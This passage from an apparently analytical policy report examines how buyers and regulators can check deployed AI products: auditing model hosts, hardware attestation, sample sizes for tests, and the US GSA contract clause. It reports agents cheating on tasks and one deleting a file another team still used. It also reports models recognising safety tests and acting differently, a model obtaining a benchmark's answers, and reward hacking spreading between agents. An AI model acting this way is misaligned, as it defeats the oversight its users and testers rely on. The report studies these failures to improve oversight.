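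The test needs several answers because a model picks its words partly at random and rarely writes the same thing twice. Suppose two answers from the same source match in 12 places on average. If answers from different sources also match in 12 places on average, the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they match in only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They compressed some by storing the model's numbers less precisely and changed others to leave a hidden statistical mark in their text. With ten answers per prompt, the test's median chance of detecting an alteration was 77.4%, but it detected the mildest compression much less often. It could nearly always tell two unrelated models apart, but the detection rate fell to about 75% for some pairs within Meta's Llama family.

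They then audited 31 services from nine companies that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit. The test flagged 11 of them, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. Some differed from Meta's original as much as a completely different model would. The paper discloses that Liang had co-founded one of the nine companies, Together AI, whose services all passed.

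A service can be flagged without being dishonest. Its host may have compressed the model to cut costs or made a mistake with a setting. For a safety check, the reason matters less than the fact that customers were not using the model as Meta had released it.

### How a host can beat the comparison

Hosts that expect an audit can prepare for it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well five methods identify a model when its host tries to avoid detection.

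| Method | What it can catch | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model who made it | A model from another developer | A hidden instruction to give a false name |
| Training a classifier to recognise writing style | Another model (about 98% accuracy) or another size of the same model (about 80%) | Compression, which leaves the classifier guessing (about 50%) |
| Comparing samples, as Gao and colleagues did | Full substitution of some larger models | Using the substitute for only some requests |
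| Checking benchmark scores | A much weaker model | Compression, or sending recognisable benchmark questions to the real model |
| Comparing the probabilities the model gives each token | Even compression or a small version change | Withholding the probabilities |

A host can mix in answers from a compressed model at little cost, and an auditor will have trouble detecting it. When a compressed model supplied a fifth of the answers, the sample comparison flagged the host only about 5% of the time, about as often as it would flag an honest host by mistake. On smaller models, its detection rate stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the compressed version. That rate is far below the 2024 median, so anyone attaching this check to a transaction could not rely on one published accuracy figure for every model.

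Benchmarks were little better at detecting compression. Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad multiple-choice exam at full precision and 77.8% after compression. Requiring identical answers does not work either. Cai and colleagues compared hosted versions of two models with their own copies, all set to choose the most likely token every time. Across 100 prompts, the outputs never matched exactly, because hardware and software differ slightly between hosts.

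Token probabilities gave the strongest evidence, but four of the 11 providers surveyed in March 2025 did not supply any. The auditor also needs a copy of the model to produce probabilities for comparison, so this check can't be used on models whose developers keep the weights secret.

Researchers have since narrowed some of these gaps. *API-TAIL* (2026) targets hosts that substitute another model only part of the time. It relies on the fact that an honest host with unusual settings shifts all its answers a little, while a host that mixes in another model produces a few answers that look very odd for the advertised one. It detected low rates of substitution with few queries and without flagging honest hosts whose settings varied. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also tries to estimate which model the host substitutes and for what share of requests.

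*KBF* (2026) identifies a model by the limits of what it knows. Across 16 commercial services, it caught all 155 of the model substitutions that would have made financial sense for a host, and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of the genuine model. The false-alarm result is less secure than the detection result, because a method that wrongly flagged one honest host in ten would still get through 16 checks without a mistake about 19% of the time. A government would need a much larger trial before refusing accounts or contracts on this basis.

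All these methods need a trustworthy reference to compare the host with. Anyone with enough computing power can run the original of an open-weight model, but for a closed model the developer's own service has to provide the reference answers. As *Real Money, Fake Models* warns, passing a comparison also does not certify that the host is serving the model faithfully, because the comparison covers only the questions the auditor asked.

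### What Moonshot found when it checked its hosts

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi K2 models, had a commercial reason to check other companies that host them. Users complained that K2 worked well on some hosts and badly on others, and they could not tell whether the model or the host was at fault. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service. It focuses on tool calls, in which a model uses other software, for example to search a database.

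One measure is whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's. *Precision* is the share of the host's calls that Moonshot's service also made, and *recall* is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. The score combines them:

**score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

The other measure is the share of tool calls that follow the required format, since other software cannot use a badly formatted call. Results from Moonshot's own service matched each other only about 76% of the time on the K2 Thinking model, so the pass mark for that model is 73%, compared with 80% for an earlier version, K2 0905. Selected results from November 2025 show why one measure is not enough.

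| Host and model | Score for calling tools at the right time | Correctly formatted calls |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks, K2 Thinking | Pass | 100% |
| Together, K2 Thinking | Pass | 85% |
| Chutes, K2 Thinking | 68% (fail) | 83% |
| Groq, K2 0905 | 70% (fail) | 100% |
| Nebius, K2 0905 | 51% (fail) | 84% |

Groq's calls were all in the right format, but its model often called a tool when Moonshot's did not, or the reverse. Chutes made 3,657 tool calls, compared with 1,958 by Moonshot's service. With this kind of fault, the hospital assistant might not look up a patient's allergies, or might look up records it didn't need.

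Much of the trouble came from ordinary software faults. About a quarter of K2 0905's tool calls were badly formatted when it ran on vLLM, a widely used free program for serving models. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account of investigating the problem, recommends versions of K2 with updated chat templates, the files that arrange a conversation into the form a model expects. Moonshot AI explains that its own service automatically corrected the labels on earlier tool calls before passing them to the model. That correction was not part of the published weights, so a host could run those exact weights and still get worse behaviour.

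This weakens any check that covers only the model's identity. The Verifier measures behaviour, which is closer to what users care about. But Moonshot scores its competitors against its own service, and it has published half of the test requests, so a host could learn to recognise them.

In 2026 Moonshot replaced the Verifier with a broader set of six checks, described in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. The first tests whether the host enforces the right settings. One version, EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, sends single small requests, some with forbidden settings that a correct host will reject, and costs almost nothing. The next check is a five-minute test of reading text from images.

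The complete set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, partly because it includes a mathematics test with very long answers. Moonshot included that test because short tests miss some memory faults and some damage from compression. A five-minute check can therefore find a badly configured host but may miss a model that gets worse the longer it works.

### Signed proof from the hardware

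Hardware attestation avoids guessing a model's identity from its answers. It depends on a protected area inside the processor, which the host's other software cannot read or alter, and works roughly as follows:

1. The host loads the model and the software that runs it into the protected area.
2. The processor calculates a hash of what the host loaded. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters any part of the file.
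3. The processor signs the hash with a secret key, and the chip maker vouches for that key.
4. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hash with the one published for the evaluated model.

A developer can publish a hash without revealing the model, so the check could also work for closed models. The host cannot pass the check by mixing in a cheaper model or recognising the auditor's questions, as long as the customer's software repeats the check and sends requests only to the protected area.

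Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slows a system by running a small Llama model on one Nvidia processor with and without it. Total output fell by about 15% with a single request and by about 3% with 64 requests at once, which is closer to commercial use. The wait for the first word of an answer rose by 9% to 16%. These slowdowns look acceptable, although a test with one small model may not predict them for a system spread over many machines.

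Getting companies to take part is harder. Hosts need suitable hardware and must offer the signatures, outsiders must be able to inspect the software in the protected area, and someone must keep a reliable list of hashes for evaluated models. Customers must also trust the chip maker. A purely mathematical proof would remove the need for that trust, but Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model.

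Attestation is the best of these methods for confirming that the same model is running. It cannot show that the model is safe, and a signature on the model alone does not cover the app maker's instructions or the tools the model can use. The app maker could include its instructions in the protected area, but then even a small edit would produce a new hash.

### How many runs does a fresh test need?

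Testing the finished product avoids these gaps, but rare failures take many runs to find. As with Mexico City's emissions retests, a system that fails in a share *p* of runs will fail at least once in *n* runs with probability:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Gray Swan's cheating test gives realistic values for *p*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The table also includes an invented system that cheats in 4.1% of runs.

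| Model | Cheating rate | Chance that 20 runs show any cheating | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 15% | 373 |
| Invented system | 4.1% | 57% | 72 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 81% | 36 |

Cheating in this test can be serious. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how an agent meant to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using.

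A 20-run test would be a poor basis for refusing anyone an account. If one failure meant rejection, the test would reject a system with the lowest cheating rate in the table about one time in seven and accept one with the highest about one time in five. A system that passed all 20 runs could still plausibly have a true failure rate of up to about 14%. Retesting makes this worse, as it did for cars. A system that fails in 8% of runs has a 65% chance of passing at least once if it takes the test five times.

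Serious evaluations are much larger. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave each of five advanced models 475 runs on hacking tasks, and all five tried to cheat, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). With that many independent runs, a tester would have about a 98% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 0.8% of runs.

A check also has to detect the failures that occur. AISI used another AI model to search the records for cheating and treats its figures as minimums because that model may miss some cases. If a detector catches only three-quarters of failures, a true rate of 0.8% looks like 0.6%, and the number of runs needed rises from 373 to 498.

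### Twenty runs of the same task

The formula assumes the runs are independent and the tasks represent what users will ask for. But failures tend to cluster. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports almost no cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in most test environments but a substantial amount in two.

A short test with a fixed budget should cover many kinds of task and repeat few of them. Suppose a system cheats in only one of 25 scenarios, and in 20% of runs there, for an average rate of 0.8%. A tester who picks one scenario at random and runs it 20 times has about a 4% chance of seeing any cheating, because they will probably pick a scenario in which the system never cheats. A tester who runs 20 different scenarios once each has a 16% chance.

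Faisal reports that Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. That makes at least 125 runs per model, and 0.8% of 125 is a single run, so the lowest cheating rates are rather uncertain. The rates are also averages over Gray Swan's scenarios. A hospital note-taking assistant has different opportunities to cheat from an agent that manages computer storage, and might fail more or less often.

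### Models that suspect a test

AI models can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised an emissions test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, and models that suspect a test make monitoring harder still. The problem extends beyond American models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated.

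A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an analysis of Anthropic's safety report, cheema (2026) notes that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic's researchers judged this partly from the model's internal activity. As cheema objects, the figure doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

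A short check may understate how often a deployed system cheats if the check looks like a test. In a small experiment by peralice, adding a line to the prompt that described the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the previous version's cheating only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial environment, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere. If they did, a check that looked like a test would measure about a fifth of the true rate.

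Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent runs into a warning or a restriction and must decide what to do. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose raised its score, and giving it a false purpose lowered it.

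These results may conflict less than they appear to. The line that reduced Fable's cheating also mentioned agent behaviour, which hinted at the test's purpose. A model that correctly infers what the tester wants can produce it, but a model that infers wrongly may fail at something it handles well in real use. Either way, the test result is a poor guide to ordinary behaviour.

Fixed public tests can also become less reliable once developers or models know them. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which a model identified the published test it was taking and obtained the answers. If every firm met the same check at sign-up, developers would soon know it, and models trained on text from the internet probably would too. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private for this reason. A host would have to keep its questions private and replace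 them regularly, or test with tasks taken from the product's real use.

### Systems that change after the check

A host can replace an AI model the night after it passes a check, so the result may no longer apply. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes that providers often alter their models without notice, for reasons that include safety updates and lower costs. Its method finds prompts on which even a tiny change in the model shifts the answers sharply, then keeps sending those prompts to detect changes. It costs about one-thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only a model's output. This makes regular monitoring affordable, but somebody would still have to find out whether a detected change was an improvement.

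The instructions around a model can matter as much as the model. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and had all 1,518 attempts checked for cheating. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with ordinary instructions to 8.5% with the strictest warning against cheating, but the stricter instructions increased it for four models. An app maker can rewrite its instructions in a minute, and neither it nor the host can safely assume whether the failure rate will rise or fall.

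A model's behaviour can also depend on the agents around it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents then cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A product that passed its check as a single agent could behave very differently once a customer connected it to other agents, even if the model and its instructions stayed the same.

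A new tool can make a harmless fault dangerous. If the hospital's assistant only drafts notes, a doctor can fill in a missing dose. If an update lets it send prescriptions to the pharmacy, the same omission might reach a patient before anyone reads the note. The earlier test would not have covered this failure because the assistant could not yet send prescriptions.

### What fits into a few minutes

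A form can easily include a declaration and a link to an earlier evaluation. These are more useful when they are specific, so the firm should give the model's exact version, the name of the model's supplier, the date of the evaluation and the tools the product can use. A host's software could immediately check that the version on the form matches the one in the evaluation.

A short check can confirm which model is running if others have done the preparation. With attestation, checking a signature takes seconds, but the supplier needs the right hardware and somebody must have already published the model's hash. Without attestation, a host could collect a few hundred short answers and compare them with stored answers from a trusted copy, probably within minutes and for about a dollar. This comparison would detect crude substitution more reliably than it would detect compression or mixing, so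 a suspicious result should prompt a closer look, not an automatic refusal.

A short check has no time for new testing beyond a quick search for obvious faults, such as wrong settings or broken tool calls. At ten minutes per run, 373 runs would take about 62 hours of computing time. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait, but the tester would still have to design tasks for the product and examine the results.

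The host transaction could instead be used to get permission for a later test. At sign-up, the firm would agree to report major changes to the model, instructions or tools. It would also agree to let an independent tester use the product unannounced, through an ordinary customer's account. The tester could then spend days on a random sample of products, as the engineering colleges in Gujarat did when they repeated only a fifth of the auditors' readings.

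## Can government purchasing carry AI safety checks?

A government that buys AI products can write a safety check into the contract, and the US federal government has begun to do this. Since 19 October 2026, a standard contract clause has let it run its own tests, including safety tests, on the large language models (LLMs) it buys. The General Services Administration (GSA), which sets up contracts that agencies across the government can use, wrote the clause (552.239-7001). Most of the clause protects government data, and only a few paragraphs concern how the models behave.

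### How one clause reaches many sellers

Much of GSA's influence comes from its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term contracts with many sellers. An agency that wants software can order from one of these contracts without negotiating every term again. The AI clause gets into them in five steps:

1. GSA's policy office publishes the clause in a memo. It used a *class deviation*, which changes the purchasing rules for a whole group of contracts at once and leaves formal rulemaking for later.
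2. Contracting officers, who sign contracts for the government, must use the new text in new contracts from the effective date. They may also use it earlier or add it to existing contracts, as Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, instructed them.
3. GSA "refreshes" the Schedule from time to time and asks the sellers already on it to accept the same changes. It planned to add the AI clause in a refresh on 6 November 2026.
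4. The seller signs, and the clause overrides anything in its own terms of service that conflicts with it.
5. The seller passes some of the duties on to its subcontractors.

JD Supra's *Total GSA Schedule Makeover* explains that refreshes let GSA keep its terms consistent across sellers who joined the Schedule at different times. The clause is already in the paperwork, just as voter registration is already in the merged form at the licence counter, so nobody has to remember to offer it.

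Existing contracts can still delay the clause. In September 2026, GSA made a 27-month agreement, lasting until about the end of 2028, that gives agencies cheaper access to OpenAI's models (Jamison, 2026, *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access*). If such a contract lacked similar terms, the clause would apply only once somebody added it, just as Motor Voter missed drivers who had renewed their licences shortly before it began.

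### Three versions in seven months

GSA issued its first draft of the clause on 6 March 2026. Sellers objected so strongly that GSA extended the comment period and postponed the clause. It published a revised draft in June, held a listening session in July and received more than 75 comments by early August. The final text appeared at the end of September.

The table's information on the two drafts comes from *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). Its information on the final text comes from *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley.

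| Issue | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Almost any AI that a contractor supplies or uses | An LLM processes government data | The government buys a product in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Contractor's internal use of AI | Covered | Covered if government data passes through it | Not covered unless the contracting officer says so |
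| AI in word processors and similar tools | Covered | Not covered | Covered if the LLM is a material feature |
| Firms behind the contractor | Contractor answers for every AI provider | Separate duties for four roles | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | Contractor must ensure it | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
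| Suspension | Until the seller fixes the problem | Until the seller fixes the problem | At any time |
| Seller's liability for the cost of removing the system | Reasonable costs | Capped at a percentage the officer sets | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The biggest reduction in scope is that the final clause normally excludes contractors' own use of AI. Under the June draft, a consultancy that used a chatbot to prepare a report for an agency might have had to comply even though it was not selling AI. The exclusion spares many firms paperwork, but an agency could still act on a report that contains the chatbot's errors.

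Although the scope shrank elsewhere, Pullin and colleagues note that the final clause covers many LLMs built into common products such as word processors, which the June draft had excluded. This matters because officials may use an AI feature in a document editor more often than a separate chatbot.

The clause also leaves out AI without a language model. The March draft covered AI systems in general, which would have included software that recognises faces or scores benefit claims for possible fraud. Since June the clause has covered only LLMs and products built around them, so most face-recognition and fraud-scoring systems need a different check.

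### What the government can test

The final clause combines tests, reports and data rules, only some of which would reveal that a product had become unsafe.

| Part of the clause | Type | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|---|
| Automated assessments | Test | The government may run its own benchmarks on the system, including for safety |
| Access to a successor model | Chance to test | The seller makes reasonable efforts to give 30 days' access before a major version change, or 15 before a minor one |
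| Notice of harmful changes | Report | The seller reports a material weakening of safeguards, or a material drop in performance or truthfulness, within seven days of identifying it |
| Notice of violations | Report | The seller reports a material violation of the clause within 72 hours |
| Record of the system's steps | Report | For systems that act in several steps, the seller provides a summary of the recorded actions and sources |
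| Suspension | Sanction | The government may stop using the LLM at any time |
| Access and deletion rules | Data | The seller limits access to government data and deletes it when the contract ends |

The assessments come closest to the fresh test a host would want. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that they apply to the system as the seller deployed and configured it for government users. The government can therefore test the hospital assistant with its instructions and tools in place. The seller must use its best efforts to provide the necessary testing tools.

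The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), let the government run assessments at any time and keep its benchmarks secret. The June draft kept both rules but required the government to reveal its methods if it penalised a seller for bias. Secrecy makes it harder for a seller to prepare its product for the test questions, but also for an honest seller to show that a question was unfair or to reproduce and fix a failure. The March draft allowed but did not require the government to share results with the seller.

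The assessments meet two of the conditions that kept auditors honest in Gujarat, because the seller neither chooses nor pays the tester. But an agency that has moved thousands of staff onto a product may not want to find a serious fault, and the clause does not require an independent party to recheck the results.

### Changes to a model after purchase

The clause deals with later changes partly through the seven-day notice, in which the seller must describe the change, its purpose, how the seller evaluated it and any harm it found.

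The seven days start when the seller *identifies* the weakened safeguard, as Zava notes, so the notice can arrive long after users encounter the problem. If a developer changes a model on 1 March and the seller discovers on 1 June that it no longer follows a safety instruction, notice on 8 June is on time. A seller that does not look for such problems may never have anything to report. The seller also judges whether the change is "material", although the government's own tests could expose a seller that judges too leniently.

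The 72-hour notice applies when someone materially violates the clause, for example by mishandling government data. A model that leaves drug doses out of notes could be dangerous without violating any data rule. The seven-day notice would be more relevant in that case if a change to the system had caused the problem. If the model had always left out doses, neither notice would clearly apply.

Access to a successor model offers more protection because it comes before the switch, so the agency can give both models the same tasks and compare the results. But the seller only has to make reasonable efforts to provide this access, and a seller that rents its model from another company may have little control over the date of the switch. Such a seller must pass on the other company's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to arrange access to the replacement.

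Zava gives a recent example. On 30 September 2026 Anthropic told developers that it would retire one version of its Claude Sonnet model on 30 November, and recommended a successor. A seller that took all five business days to pass this on would have told the agency on 7 October, leaving 54 days to compare the models. That is more than the clause's target of 30 days, but an agency that had not prepared its test cases could easily lose most of that time. Zava argues that a buyer without its own tests can't make use of the evaluation window.

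### A right that nobody has to use

Contracting officers must insert the clause, but the clause does not require anyone to run the assessments. The government only "reserves the right" to run them, so an agency could sign hundreds of contracts containing the clause without ever testing a product.

Many benefit offices stopped offering voter registration even though the law required it, and an agency with no duty to test AI systems has even less reason to spend staff time on testing.

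An invented example shows how much depends on the offer rate. Suppose companies sell 1,000 LLM products and federal agencies buy 200 of them under the clause. If agencies test one in ten of those 200, they test 20 products, or 2% of the total. Doubling the number of products under the clause would raise the number tested to 40, while testing every product already under it would raise that number to 200.

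Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposed in May 2026 that AI should go through a safety review before any sale to the government. The review would be a condition of purchase, so an agency could not forget it. It would also happen while the seller still wanted the contract and before officials depended on the product.

Reviewing before the sale would delay every purchase, however, even of low-risk products, and a small office of reviewers could soon have a long queue. The seller would also know when the test was coming, whereas GSA's assessments can come unannounced. The government would still need later tests, like those the GSA clause allows, to catch changes to the product.

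The two approaches would work better together. A short review before the sale could confirm the exact model, its earlier evaluations and the tools it can use. The contract could *require* the government to test a random sample of products each year and publish how many it tested. Congress or an outside group could use that count to see whether agencies were using their right to test, much as Missouri's monthly figures showed which offices were registering voters.

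### Declarations in state purchasing

State and local governments have relied more on vendors' declarations than on tests. In 2024 California began asking bidders to disclose any generative AI in the products or services they offered and to fill in a factsheet about it. The GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that began in San José, publishes a template for AI vendor factsheets, which a small town can copy without hiring its own specialists.

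A town that cannot test a product is unlikely to spot a wrong answer on a factsheet. But a shared template may save sellers from filling in a different form for each government.

GSA's contracts could extend federal checks to some of these buyers. Federal law lets state and local governments buy information technology through GSA's Schedule, and the March draft defined "Government" to include everyone entitled to buy through GSA. A town ordering from the Schedule might then benefit from a test a federal agency had already run, but only if the agency shared the result.

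### Who answers for somebody else's model?

The companies that objected to the June draft disagreed about who should carry the duties. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that the draft applied to the entire supply chain, including developers that might have no contract with the government. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports objections from both ends of that chain.

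Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes open-weight models, argued that the developer of an open-weight model may never receive government data and cannot promise to protect data it never sees. As a result, it said, agencies would in effect be unable to buy products built on that model. Palantir, which sells software platforms that run other companies' models, called it irrational to hold the platform responsible for a model it did not make and cannot control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

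The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members make a large share of the sales under GSA contracts, wrote *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). According to Will, the Coalition argued that contractors can be responsible only for what they control, and that they generally cannot guarantee a model's neutrality or stop its developer's staff from reviewing content.

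GSA largely accepted Nvidia's argument. Duties now pass only to subcontractors that handle government data and work on designing, developing, deploying or running the LLM. Palantir got less of what it wanted, because the main contractor is still responsible for carrying out the clause and must use its "best efforts" in vetting AI subcontractors.

For example, a federal hospital might buy the note-taking assistant through a GSA contract, with the app maker as the main contractor. If the app maker sends each consultation to a model hosted by its developer, the developer handles government data and takes on duties under the clause. If the app maker instead runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer never sees a consultation and has no duties under the clause, even if the model is the same.

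Applying a contract clause only to firms that receive the data makes sense for confidentiality, because a firm that never receives patient records cannot leak them. It makes less sense for safety, because the firm that needs to fix a problem may not be one that receives the data. If a model often drops the last item in a list, its developer may be the only firm that can retrain it properly, whether or not it has seen the hospital's data.

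Still, the government can test the finished product without first settling who is at fault. If the assistant leaves out doses, the hospital can stop using it whether the model or the app maker's instructions caused the error. The app maker can then change the instructions, switch to another model or lose the order. Palantir's objection is stronger when the government wants to charge the seller for the failure, but the 25% cap limits that cost. On a $400,000 order, the seller would owe at most $100,000 towards removing the system.

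Product tests are also useful because they can cover open-weight models. White House officials said in August 2026 that federal security reviews would cover only closed models for now, according to a New York Times report that Will cites. GSA can assess a product built on either kind of model, as long as the government buys it under the clause.

GSA also does not require contractors to pass rules about foreign ownership or control down the supply chain for *fully open* models, whose weights, code and training data are all public. Open-weight models do not get this exception if their developers keep the training code and data private. The distinction matters little for a safety test, since a fully open model can fail in the same ways.

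### Can the buyers do the testing?

Most contracting officers know how to compare prices and enforce terms, but testing whether an AI agent cheats or ignores a restriction takes different skills. If each agency had to write its own tests, many would probably run a few demonstrations or none. Even good testers usually wouldn't have time to do enough test runs during a purchase.

Like the licence clerk who left decisions about eligibility to election officials, a contracting officer could check that the form lists the product's version and tools, then send it to a central team of testers. If 40 agencies bought the same assistant, the team could test the underlying model once and share the result with all of them.

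Central testing would not cover everything, because one agency might use the assistant only to draft letters while another lets it change payment records. The central team would need to test some products in the agencies' own settings, starting with those that can do the most damage. The team could manage this if it tested a sample of configurations, but probably not if it had to test every one before anyone could use it.

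The clause gives testers a good starting point because it covers the live system and requires sellers to help connect the tests. It also gives agencies whatever record a multi-step system keeps of what it did. Zava quotes the clause's warning that this record is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". A tester can use it to see which files an agent opened, but should not rely on it to learn why the agent opened them.

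### Would sellers go elsewhere?

Small firms are the most likely to stop selling to the government, because large firms can spread the cost of lawyers and documentation over many contracts. The contractors' association PSC (2026) asked GSA for a phased start and warned about disproportionate compliance burdens.

GSA reduced the burden on sellers. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft already protected trade secrets in the documents that sellers hand over, and gave sellers written notice and time to fix a problem before termination. The final version then exempted most internal use of AI and many subcontractors. But Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still saw several parts that could discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

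It is too early to tell whether many firms will leave. In October 2026, days after the clause took effect, GSA announced its first direct contract with a small business under OneGov, the programme that also produced the OpenAI deal. The seller is (US)AI, a Maryland software firm (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*). One contract is weak evidence that firms will stay, especially since the two sides may have agreed most of its terms before the final clause came out.

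Large firms could also avoid the clause by selling to the government outside GSA's contracts, as several companies warned GSA they might. That would reduce the clause's coverage without reducing the government's use of AI. A rule for all federal purchasing would close much of this gap. But Palantir disputes that GSA has the authority to make such a rule by itself, so Congress or the bodies that write the general purchasing rules might have to act.

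Agencies could also ask less of products that can do little harm. A tool that suggests meeting titles might need only a declaration, while an agent that can approve payments would need a full test. This would be a better way to protect small sellers than exempting them by size, because a small firm's agent can lose as much money as a large firm's.

### When the buyer wants fewer safeguards

A government can use its purchasing power to push sellers to remove safeguards as well as add them. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products.

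GSA published its first draft soon after the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic", as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes it. The draft would have given the government a licence to use each AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred systems from refusing a request because of the seller's or developer's discretionary policies, though it did not require anyone to retrain a model. These terms would have settled the dispute in the government's favour, but the timing does not prove that the dispute led to them.

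The March draft therefore let the government test a model for safety while forbidding some of the safeguards its developer had chosen. One can reasonably argue that elected governments, not private companies, should decide how to use lawful tools, and that an agency needs to know a product will not suddenly refuse a task. But "lawful" is a low standard for a technology that legislators have hardly begun to regulate, and a developer may know about dangers in its model that the buyer does not.

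GSA dropped both provisions in June. Pullin and colleagues report that the revised licence covers only the purposes in the contract and the features the seller offers commercially. This allows the seller to keep its ordinary safeguards. The change suggests that public comments can correct a bad clause, though a later administration could ask for the same terms again.

The arguments about political bias followed a similar course. An executive order of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only LLMs that follow "unbiased AI principles", and GSA's March draft gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. The final clause cut the list of principles, but sellers must still provide related documents on request, and the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content".

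Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that testing for bias was reasonable but that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still use the clause to pressure a seller, although the final version left less room for this than the drafts. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the cuts because she considered the original requirement unworkable, both technically and as a contract term.

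The power to suspend a product at any time creates the same difficulty. An agency that finds a dangerous fault should not have to wait for a legal dispute to end before acting. But an official could suspend a product because it gave a politically unwelcome answer, and the seller might find it hard to prove that this was the reason. The June wording tied suspension to performance problems. The final version does not, so agencies can act faster but can also abuse the power more easily.

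Congress could reduce this risk by listing the safety failures that agencies must test for, assigning the tests to a technical body outside the buying agency, and requiring written reasons for any suspension longer than a few days. Agencies could still refuse to buy products they dislike, but it would be easier to tell a failed safety test from a political dispute. A developer that kept a safeguard the buyer disliked could at least cite a published test result.

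## Can app stores carry AI safety checks?

GSA's contract clause doesn't cover the apps people install on their own phones. Most of those apps come through Apple's or Google's store, and both companies already refuse apps that break their rules. A legislature could therefore make an AI safety check another condition of listing.

### Submitting a chatbot

Suppose a small firm makes a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, using a language model it rents from another company. Under Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, the submission works roughly as follows:

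1. The firm describes the app, links to its privacy policy and answers the questions that determine the app's age rating.
2. It gives reviewers a working account and keeps its servers running so that they can try the chatbot.
3. It explains any feature that is not obvious in notes to the reviewers.
4. Apple scans the app for malware, and an expert reviews it.
5. Apple approves or rejects the app. The firm can appeal or try again, but Apple takes longer over an app it has repeatedly rejected for the same reason.

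A few of the rules mention AI directly. PPC Land's *Apple tightens app store age controls and data sharing disclosure* reported a change in November 2025 that requires developers to tell users where their personal data is shared, "including with third-party AI", and to get explicit permission before sharing it. Another rule makes developers responsible for chatbots and plug-ins that their app offers but does not contain. They must filter objectionable material, let users report content and respond in good time.

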